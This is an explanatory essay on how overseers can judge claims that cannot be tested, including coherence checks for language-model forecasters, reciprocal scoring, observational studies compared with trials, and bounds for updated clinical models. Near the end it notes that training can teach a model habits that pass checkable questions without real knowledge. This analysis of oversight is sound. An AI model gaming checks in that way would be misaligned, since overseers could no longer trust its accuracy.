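Nobody can observe what today's climate would be like without emissions, but an overseer can ask a forecaster several related questions about it and check whether the answers are consistent. If two answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. An overseer can also compare one forecaster's answers with another's, or compare a claim about the past with what historians know of the period.

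### Turning a contradiction into a profit

Suppose a forecaster gives a recession a 50% chance. In reply to separate questions, the same forecaster puts the chance at 80% if oil prices double and 40% if they do not, and says oil prices have a 50% chance of doubling. If A is a recession and B is a doubling of oil prices, the rules of probability require

P(A) = P(B) × P(A | B) + P(not B) × P(A | not B)

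= 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

The direct answer was 0.5, so the four numbers cannot all be right.

If the forecaster were willing to bet at these odds, a trader could make a certain profit. Each contract pays $1 if its event happens and costs the forecaster's stated probability. A conditional contract gives a refund if its condition is not met. The trader buys one contract on a recession and sells three others, including four tenths of a contract on oil prices doubling. The table shows the trader's profit in cents:

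| Trade | Oil doubles, recession | Oil doubles, no recession | Oil does not double, recession | Oil does not double, no recession |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buy "recession" at 50 | 50 | −50 | 50 | −50 |
| Sell "recession if oil doubles" at 80 | −20 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Sell "recession if oil does not double" at 40 | 0 | 0 | −60 | 40 |
| Sell 0.4 of "oil doubles" at 50 | −20 | −20 | 20 | 20 |
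| Total | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. Forecasts are coherent if some probability distribution fits them all, and Bruno de Finetti proved that this is true exactly when no Dutch book against them exists. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) use this theorem in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They measure incoherence by the largest certain profit per dollar staked, because doubling every bet would double the total profit.

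The profit does not show which answer is wrong. The forecaster could remove the contradiction by raising to 60% the chance of a recession or lowering to 25% the chance that oil prices double.

Removing a contradiction can guarantee a better score, though often only a slightly better one. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning and a 60% chance of losing. Lowering both forecasts by 5 percentage points reduces the sum of their squared errors from 0.61 to 0.605 if the candidate wins, and from 0.41 to 0.405 if the candidate loses.

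### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether incoherence predicts inaccuracy. They started with 242 questions from forecasting platforms and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles, all about events after the tested models' training cutoffs. GPT-4o combined these into sets of related questions for ten checks, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Each forecaster was one of eight language models, prompted with or without instructions to reason step by step. The forecasters answered each question separately, and most answered 5,000 sets.

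The main measure is the profit a trader could be certain of making in a market where prices move as the trader buys. Answers fail a check if this profit reaches 0.01, which is about what a trader could make from forecasts of 50% and 60% for two outcomes that cannot both happen. The recession forecasts also give a profit of almost exactly 0.01. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the type of check applied to the recession forecasts on nearly half of the sets.

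The table gives the correlation between each forecaster's incoherence and its Brier score. A positive number means that less coherent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| The recession check | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

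For comparison, the models' error rates on a general exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, so the combined checks were only somewhat more informative than general ability. The study also covered few forecasters, and Paleka and colleagues later included its news questions among the datasets with questions too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand.

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the first two checks in the table without using any information about the questions. It fails the third because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. This may partly explain why the third check was a better guide to accuracy.

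Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve GPT-4o mini's forecasts by adjusting them to remove contradictions. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks used to adjust them, but they weren't reliably more accurate or better on other checks. Training a model for coherence is risky because it can learn to pass the checks without learning more about the world.

More recent work has had some success in improving accuracy and coherence together. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, trained a small language model to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts after reading its reasoning on a group of related questions. On questions from ForecastBench, this improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138 and cut the measures of incoherence by 82–90%. Without the written reasoning, the improvement in Brier score shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%, so most of the gain depended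 on information beyond the probabilities. A language model not trained for the task removed every measured contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse.

Andrews and Sarkar compared 15 models on questions about the next day's return on a stock, such as whether it would fall within a given range. The certain profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, although some of the models' training data may have included the outcomes.

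Irrelevant remarks such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. Asking it all 14 questions about a stock at once nearly eliminated the contradictions. Testers who want to know whether separate users will get compatible answers therefore have to ask each question in a separate conversation.

An overseer can also use contradictions to find individual answers that need rechecking. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models problems with known correct probabilities and compared each model's direct answer with the one implied by its answers to parts of the problem. The average gap was under 2 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In every model, direct answers with large gaps had two to five times the error of those with small gaps. Some of this difference is automatic, because two answers that are far apart cannot both be close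 to the truth. When the direct and implied answers disagreed, the more accurate one varied by model.

In one of Potash's problems, DeepSeek V4-Pro gave a conditional prediction instead of an interventional one. The task was to estimate the probability that a battery would keep most of its capacity if someone charged it slowly, based on records in which technicians had chosen the charging speed. The model answered 67%, the rate among batteries the technicians had charged slowly. This was too high because one production line's batteries both lasted longer and were charged slowly more often. The model's own answers about each line implied the correct figure, 60.5%.

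### Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other

Another way to get forecasts on questions without outcomes is to pay forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, describe the method:

1. The organizer recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two teams that cannot communicate.
2. Everyone answers the same questions, such as how many people would die from a disease under a certain policy.
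3. The organizer pays each person more the closer their answer is to the other team's median.

A forecaster who expects the other team to research the question well and report honestly should do the same, because the best guess at the truth is then also the best guess at the other team's answer.

But forecasters can also match each other's answers without researching the question. Karger and colleagues imagine three people predicting how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, who win a prize if their answers match. They could all say zero, or all repeat a figure from a quick search. These shortcuts stop working if everyone knows that at least one person will always research the question fully, and everyone expects full research to lead to the same answer.

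In the first experiment, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities, including oil prices, temperatures and Covid-19 cases, about two weeks ahead. The researchers randomly assigned them to groups that could win prizes by being accurate, by matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, or by lottery. The table shows each group's median error relative to the lottery group's average, in units of the lottery group's standard deviation. More negative numbers mean smaller errors.

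| Basis for the prize | Error of central forecasts | Error of full range of forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Matching the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Rewarding agreement with the panel worked about as well as rewarding accuracy for central forecasts and slightly worse for the full range. But the superforecasters on the panel were competing for accuracy prizes, so the experiment did not test what happens when two groups can be scored only against each other.

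The second study used two such groups, though it had no control group. In summer 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters predicted US Covid-19 deaths under no sudden policy change, under each of 11 policies, and under two combinations of policies. Their instructions were to assume that each policy took effect immediately. This avoided the problem with the forecast about a pause in AI training, where the policy itself would be evidence of a crisis.

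The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. They predicted that combining a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would reduce deaths the most, by over 40,000 in 2020. Some later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the small effect of banning only large gatherings. The teams ranked the stay-at-home order as the most effective single policy. Several studies found weak evidence for such orders, but the orders they examined were often less strict than the one the teams assessed.

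The combined median forecast for deaths in 2020 without a sudden policy change was 280,000, but the actual number was just under 379,000. That error is more than twice the largest predicted policy effect. It may partly cancel out in comparisons between policies, but it shows that agreement between experienced teams does not guarantee accuracy.

Reciprocal scoring can even discourage someone from correcting a shared error. Suppose one forecaster had good evidence for 380,000 deaths, and thought the other team would say 380,000 if it found the same evidence and 280,000 if it did not. If she gave the other team a 20% chance of finding it, and her payment fell with the squared distance from their median, her best report would be

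0.2 × 380,000 + 0.8 × 280,000 = 300,000.

Karger and colleagues propose large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But if they all rely on the same source, that chance could be as high as 90%. In an anonymous survey after the study, 7 of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the average difference was small.

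In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using the method for long-range questions about threats to humanity. These questions need a substitute for outcomes, but a shared error is hard to discover without outcomes.

### Standards for historical counterfactuals

Karger and colleagues suggest that reciprocal scoring could also help settle disputes about historical counterfactuals. Scholars usually judge such claims by argument. *Forum on “Symposium on Counterfactual Analysis”* (Elman, Ferguson and Mueller, 2017) discusses eight standards from the political scientist Jack Levy, who built on work by Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin. The right-hand column applies them to the claim that the United States would not have invaded Iraq in 2003 if Al Gore had won the 2000 presidential election.

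| Standard | What it requires | In the Gore example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clarity | State the change, the result and the steps between them | Explain why Gore would have decided against an invasion |
| Minimal change | Alter the past as little as possible | Change a few hundred votes in Florida |
| Compatibility | Allow for everything else the change would have altered | Gore would have had different advisers |
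| Known regularities | Respect well-established generalizations | Explain any departure from how presidents usually respond to threats |
| Historical accuracy | Get the actual facts right | Check what Gore said about Iraq at the time |
| Closeness in time | Avoid long chains of events | The invasion came about two years after the inauguration |
| Possible return | Ask whether later events would have led to the same result anyway | The September 11 attacks could have pushed Gore towards war |
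| Comparison | Build a case for the opposite result too | Argue that Gore would have invaded |

The last standard comes from the political scientist Frank Harvey, who argues that a Gore presidency would more plausibly have led to war with Iraq as well. If he is right, someone who blames Bush's election will draw the wrong lesson from the war.

The historian Niall Ferguson finds most of the standards useful but rejects the one about known regularities, because he knows of no well-established generalizations in history. Levy agrees there are few, and would often accept weaker generalizations that hold only under certain conditions. Ferguson also wants scholars to consider only alternatives that people at the time thought of and recorded. Levy considers this too strict, since it would exclude alternatives considered by people who were afraid to write down their thoughts or left no records.

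The minimal-change standard also affects which causes scholars study. The historian Francis Gavin warns that counterfactual arguments can favor accidents and individual decisions, which are easy to imagine differently, over deeper causes such as the structure of an economy. Richard Evans, a historian skeptical of counterfactual arguments in general, argues that major events usually have so many causes that removing one would not prevent them. Ferguson replies that small decisions can have enormous consequences. If so, a small change to the past could lead to a very different history, as in the chaotic simulations.

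Benjamin Mueller, an international relations scholar, objects that society is too complex to justify as much certainty as Levy's and Harvey's approach implies. The eight standards can show that a claim is vague or leaves out the September 11 attacks, but careful scholars could meet all of them and still disagree about whether Gore would have gone to war.

### A consistent account that everyone shares

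Passing all these checks is not enough, as the hospital's original treatment shows. Its trial results fit both world A, where the treatment helps 20% of patients and harms nobody, and world B, where it helps 60% and harms 40%. If the trial is the only evidence, ten experts could agree that they are in world A and still be wrong.

Their numbers are consistent with each other and with the trial, so a trader could not use them to make a guaranteed profit. The claim changes only whether a patient gets the treatment, and it contradicts no known medical rule. Reciprocal scoring would give all ten perfect scores.

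Ten experts who agree on one account and pass every check could still all be wrong, because ten others could agree on a contradictory account and pass every check too. Passing the checks therefore cannot confirm either account.

The checks can still rule out some claims. If another expert were right that the treatment helps 30% of patients and harms 20%, the recovery rates in the trial would differ by 10 percentage points. They differ by 20, so the medical director can reject the claim without knowing how any patient would have done under the other option.

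## Applying tested results to untested cases

When nobody can test a claim, an overseer often relies on the past record of whoever made it. RCT-DUPLICATE, a project that compares studies of insurance records with drug trials, depends on this inference. Duke-Margolis (2022), a health policy institute at Duke University, quotes the project's reasoning that if studies of ordinary health records consistently match published trials and predict the results of ongoing ones, people can have more confidence in such studies where no trial exists.

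Applying tested results to untested cases assumes that the untested cases resemble the tested ones in whatever made the method succeed. A thermometer that has been accurate in a hundred rooms will probably be accurate in the next room, but it may fail in an oven, and testing it in a thousand more rooms would not reveal that. Relying on a method in new cases therefore requires some evidence that they resemble the tested ones, as well as a good record.

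### Job training without the lottery

In the mid-1970s, the National Supported Work program gave disadvantaged Americans a job for 9 to 18 months, along with counseling. Organizers chose participants by lottery from qualified applicants. *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (LaLonde, 1986) used the lottery to estimate that the program later raised annual earnings by $851 for women and $886 for men, in 1982 dollars.

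He then set the control group aside and tried to reproduce the trial's results using comparison groups from two national surveys, as a researcher without a trial would have to. A comparison with male household heads in general, adjusted for age, schooling and race, suggested that the program cut men's earnings by $8,067. When he adjusted for everything on record, including earlier earnings, the estimates for men ranged from a loss of $1,228 to a gain of $1,466, depending on the comparison group. The estimates for women ranged from a loss of $99 to a gain of $2,919.

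One comparison group looked almost ideal. It consisted of women who had received welfare in 1975 and were not working when surveyed in 1976. Here are the average annual earnings:

| | 1975, before the program | 1979, after it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women in the program | $895 | $4,670 |
| The trial's control group | $877 | $3,819 |
| Women from the survey | $937 | $1,602 |

The survey group passed the same statistical checks as the control group, but using it for comparison gave an estimate more than $2,000 too high. The control group's earnings rose a lot without the program, while the survey group's did not. One possible reason is that the women in the control group had applied for a job program, so they may have been more eager or able to work.

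Statistical methods have improved since then, and Imbens and Xu (2025) applied modern ones to the same program in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*. In a widely used subset of the men's data, the trial showed a gain of $1,794, and several methods came close to that figure when the comparison group came from one of the surveys. When the comparison group came from the other survey and the analysis was limited to comparable men, the trial's estimate was $306. The methods' estimates were all negative, but too imprecise to rule out $306. Most estimates for LaLonde's original sample of men were also negative.

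Imbens and Xu also ran a placebo test, which estimates a program's effect on something it could not have affected, in this case earnings in 1975, before the training began. The correct answer is zero, but every method found a large loss, even with the survey data that had reproduced the trial's result. The earlier match was therefore probably partly luck, and Imbens and Xu warn that it may have given researchers a "false sense of confidence".

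A placebo test needs no trial, so a researcher can run one in the untested case itself. In a study of how lottery winnings affect work, the data passed such tests using six years of earlier earnings, which supports the study's conclusions. But passing a placebo test does not prove that a conclusion is correct. LaLonde's comparison of 1975 earnings was also a placebo test, and the misleading group of women passed it.

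### Imitating drug trials with insurance claims

RCT-DUPLICATE tested the same inference in medicine. In 2023, Wang and Schneeweiss, in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, reported its results for 32 drug trials. For each trial, the researchers:

1. wrote down who could take part, which treatments the trial compared, what outcome it measured and for how long;
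2. looked for the closest equivalents in three American databases of insurance claims;
3. matched patients who started one drug with similar patients who started the other, using more than 100 characteristics;
4. registered the full plan before comparing outcomes, then ran the analysis and compared its result with the trial's.

They chose trials that seemed possible to imitate, so these results describe favorable conditions. After seeing how the imitations went, they also divided them into 16 close ones and 16 looser ones:

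| | Close imitations | Looser imitations | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation with the trials' effects | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Estimate inside the trial's 95% interval | 88% | 50% | 66% |
| Compatible result on statistical significance | 94% | 56% | 75% |

The looser imitations often measured a different effect from the trial. Several lung disease trials made patients stop their existing medication when they joined. Duke-Margolis' *Slide Deck FDA Webinar on the RCT DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026) calls this a "take-away-what-works" trial. Some of the benefit measured in such a trial may come from sparing patients the harm of losing a drug they needed, which patients in ordinary practice are not forced to give up. In one of these trials, IMPACT, the treatment reduced the rate of bad outcomes by 15%, while the claims study suggested a 13% increase.

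Missing records caused other mismatches. Three trials compared drugs that patients started in the hospital and that seem to begin working within days. Insurance claims do not list drugs given in the hospital, so the claims studies began after discharge and left out everyone who had already died. In three other trials, the benefits took a long time to appear, but patients in ordinary practice tended to stop taking the drugs sooner than trial participants did.

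Close imitation removes these differences, leaving mainly confounding and chance. The high agreement among the close imitations suggests that adjustment can remove most of the confounding when the records cover the important patient characteristics. Adjustment does not always work this well. For three diabetes trials with a placebo group, the claims studies had to use a much cheaper class of drugs in place of the placebo. Patients on those drugs were probably poorer, and claims contain little information about income. One of these trials found no effect on the rate of heart problems, while the claims study imitating it found a 19% reduction.

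Some of the agreement was also easy to achieve. Among the close imitations, 14 of the 16 estimates fell within the trial's interval, but about 10 did so even before the researchers matched the patients. The researchers also produced estimates for two trials before those trials had reported, so they could not have adjusted their methods to fit the results, and both estimates agreed with the trials. But the trials' intervals were wide enough to include the unmatched estimates as well. One ran from a 41% reduction in risk to a 179% increase. These two agreements therefore provide little evidence of whether the matching worked.

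For an untested drug question, the overseer can ask whether the records show when treatment began, who had which outcome, and why doctors chose one drug over another. Researchers can also check outcomes whose answers they already know. Wang and Schneeweiss did this for 35 outcomes and got the expected result for 83%. However, four of the five claims studies that disagreed most with their trials had passed this check. A study can correctly find that a drug has no effect on pneumonia, yet the same records may still fail to measure the drug's effect on breathing.

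### Advertising on Facebook

Better data do not necessarily solve the problem. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) analyzed 663 randomized advertising experiments on Facebook, with a median of about 7.3 million users each. Facebook had randomly assigned users to a group that could see a campaign's ads or a group that could not. To imitate an analyst without an experiment, the researchers ignored the second group and compared people in the first group who saw an ad with those who did not, adjusting for differences using more than 5,000 facts about each user.

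The table shows the median lift, the percentage by which ads appeared to increase each action:

| Action | Experiments | Machine learning adjustment | Matching similar users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding an item to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Suppose a shop would make 1,000 sales without a campaign and needs 100 more to cover the campaign's cost. A lift of 5% gives it 50 more sales, so the campaign loses money. An analyst who estimated a lift of 24% would expect 240 more sales and recommend repeating the campaign.

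The adjustment failed because Facebook does not show ads at random. Each time a user could see an ad, an automatic auction picks one, based partly on how likely the user is estimated to respond, so the people who see an ad were often already more likely to buy. Correcting for this selection would require the details of each auction, which platforms typically do not keep. Gordon and colleagues consider this more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". The estimates were better in experiments with more users, but still not reliable.

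In the advertising studies, errors were smaller for campaigns aimed at a broad audience than for those aimed at people who had probably already dealt with the advertiser. An analyst could use that pattern to judge how much to trust an estimate for an untested campaign. But the good results in medicine are no reason to trust an advertising estimate, even though the statistical methods are similar, because the advertising studies lacked the records of important confounders that the medical claims studies had.

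### A new model and an old trial

Hospitals face the same problem when a developer updates a model after a trial. The model might, for example, warn doctors when a patient may be developing a dangerous illness. Repeating the trial for every update would be slow and expensive. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) shows how to use the old trial to bound survival under the new model.

A model affects patients through its alerts and through how seriously doctors take them. Chen and Oberst therefore assume that, for the same patient and the same alert, a better-performing model never leads to a worse outcome, because doctors trust it at least as much. They also assume that when a model raises no alert, doctors act as they would without any model. The bounds then follow in five steps:

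1. Divide the patients into groups according to the information the model uses.
2. If the new model would raise no alert for a group, use the survival rate of similar patients who had no alert in the trial.
3. If the new model would raise an alert and a trial model also did, use the survival rate under that alert. It is a lower limit if the trial model performed worse than the new one, an upper limit if it performed better, and the exact answer if they performed equally well.
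4. If no trial model ever raised an alert for the group, allow any survival rate from 0% to 100%.
5. Average the limits over all the groups.

Chen and Oberst simulate a small example with four groups of equal size and a trial with three arms. One arm has no model, one has a model that raises alerts for group 2, and one has a model that raises them for groups 3 and 4. The developer is considering two new models. The "broad" model would raise alerts for groups 2, 3 and 4, and the "high-risk" model for groups 1 and 2. Both new models are more accurate than either model in the trial.

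| Group | Chance of illness | Survival without an alert | Survival with an alert in the trial | Limits for the broad model | Limits for the high-risk model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 30% | never tried | 30% | 0–100% |
| 2 | 70% | 40% | 94% | 94–100% | 94–100% |
| 3 | 60% | 30% | 84% | 84–100% | 30% |
| 4 | 50% | 20% | 74% | 74–100% | 20% |
| All | 68% | 30% | | 70–83% | 36–63% |

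The better of the two trial models led to 57% survival, so under these assumptions the broad model is an improvement. It is also certain to save more lives than the high-risk model, even though it predicts illness correctly only 47.5% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the high-risk model. In the simulation, alerts about group 1 help little, as if doctors were already watching those patients closely.

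A trial with at least two models can partly test the assumption about trust, which is needed to apply the trial's results to the new model. If both models raise an alert for the same kind of patient, and those patients do worse under the better-performing model, the assumption is false. Patients without an alert should also do equally well in every arm. Chen and Oberst therefore recommend including several models in a trial, which also leaves fewer patient groups in which alerts are untested.

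Passing these tests does not show that the assumption will hold for the next model. The broad model would raise alerts for 75% of patients, but no model in the trial raised them for more than 50%. If doctors start to ignore alerts when there are too many, the true survival rate could be below the 70% limit, and no arm of the trial had enough alerts to reveal this. Chen and Oberst acknowledge that a single number for performance may be too simple.

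Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, narrow the bounds with two different assumptions. One is that a correct prediction leads to an outcome at least as good as an incorrect one, all else being equal. In group 1, an alert would be correct for the 90% of patients who would become ill, so only among the other 10% could it cause the death of someone who would otherwise survive. Since 30% of the group survive without an alert, at least 20% must survive with one. This raises the lower limit for the high-risk model from 36% to 41%.

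That is the assumption that a treatment harms nobody, restricted to correct alerts, and it can be false for the same reason. A correct alert could lead a doctor to try an aggressive treatment that kills a frail patient who would have survived the illness, and the trial cannot rule this out.

Zhang and colleagues' other assumption relates outcomes to how well the model predicts for each subgroup of patients, instead of for all patients. Suppose doctors' trust depended only on accuracy within each of the four groups. The broad model's alerts would be exactly as accurate in each group as the trial models' alerts were, so its survival rate would have to be a single value, about 70%. In the simulation the true rate is 71%, because trust there depends on overall accuracy. The error is small here, but it shows that a stronger assumption can narrow the range without any new data. Zhang and colleagues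 found in simulations that their method can give more informative bounds than earlier work.

### Near-term accuracy and long-term risk

It is unclear whether a good record on short-term forecasts should make a forecaster's predictions about the distant future more credible. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some questions could be answered within a few years, while others concerned human extinction by 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

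The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on those 38, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat extending the trend.

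Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Both groups also overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. According to Forecasting Research Institute staff, participants stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released.

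The most accurate forecasters did not mostly agree about long-term risks, which leaves out one possible reason to prefer their view. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. An overseer therefore cannot use these accuracy records to choose between high and low estimates.

Short-term skill may still be useful for long-term forecasting, but the results so far give no evidence that it is. The study compared people's short-term accuracy with their opinions about 2100, because nobody can yet measure how accurate those opinions are. The next large group of questions will be settled in 2030, and the institute plans to compare accuracy over the eight years to 2030 with accuracy over the first three.

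The short-term questions also differ from the long-term ones because many concerned slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen, so predicting no change worked well. A global catastrophe would be a sudden break with the past, so someone who always predicts no change would have an excellent record until one happened.

In another Forecasting Research Institute project, 22 people who disagreed about AI discussed their reasons. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. If the risk were spread evenly over 75 years, the concerned group's figure would imply a 97% chance of no catastrophe in the first ten, and the skeptics' figure would imply a chance of more than 99.9%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore favor the skeptics' forecast by a ratio of only about 1.03 to 1.

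To get better evidence, the participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their long-term estimates. Such a question helps only if the two sides expect different answers. It also tests the steps that each side thinks lead to a catastrophe, so its value depends on whether they have identified the right steps.

### Why the tested cases are often the easy ones

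An overseer rarely sees a random sample of a model's claims tested. The unchecked claims are like the applicants a lender refuses, who never get the chance to repay or default, and the overseer learns nothing about them by checking more of the claims that are easy to check.

Each of the tests above covered a selected set of cases. RCT-DUPLICATE left out trials that researchers could not imitate using insurance claims. The advertising experiments came from companies that chose to experiment, and Gordon and colleagues caution that other advertisers probably differ. The first tournament questions to get answers were necessarily the short-term ones. Features that make a claim easy to check, such as a short wait or good records, can also make it easy to get right, so the model may be less accurate on untested claims than on tested ones.

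If the untested claims are possible but expensive to check, the overseer can check a random sample of them, much as the lender used a lottery. This works for a question about a drug that a trial could answer, but not for a claim that no experiment can test.

Training can make the selection worse, because developers can reward a model for correct answers only on questions whose answers someone can check. Suppose training raises a model's accuracy on such questions from 80% to 95%. The model could have reached 95% either by learning more about the world, which would help with other questions too, or by learning habits that work mainly on checkable questions, such as predicting that dramatic events will not happen before a deadline.

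Researchers can make this mistake without training an AI model. The subset of the job-training data on which modern methods did well became a standard benchmark, and most studies of new methods paired it with the same survey. Imbens and Xu found that this combination appears to be an outlier in how closely estimates based on it match the trial's results. A method's success on it was therefore poor evidence of how it would perform on other programs, however many studies repeated the test.

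A better test is to keep a whole category of questions out of training. Developers could train a forecaster on questions that take a month to settle and test it on questions that take a year, or train it on one country and test it on another. A large drop in accuracy would be a reason not to apply the model to cases even less like its training data. The models trained on related studies failed a test like this when they predicted the effect of the Swedish vaccination payment. A small drop would support using the model for somewhat longer waits or somewhat different countries. But developers can hold back only questions whose answers they can eventually get, so this test cannot measure how much accuracy falls on questions nobody can ever check.
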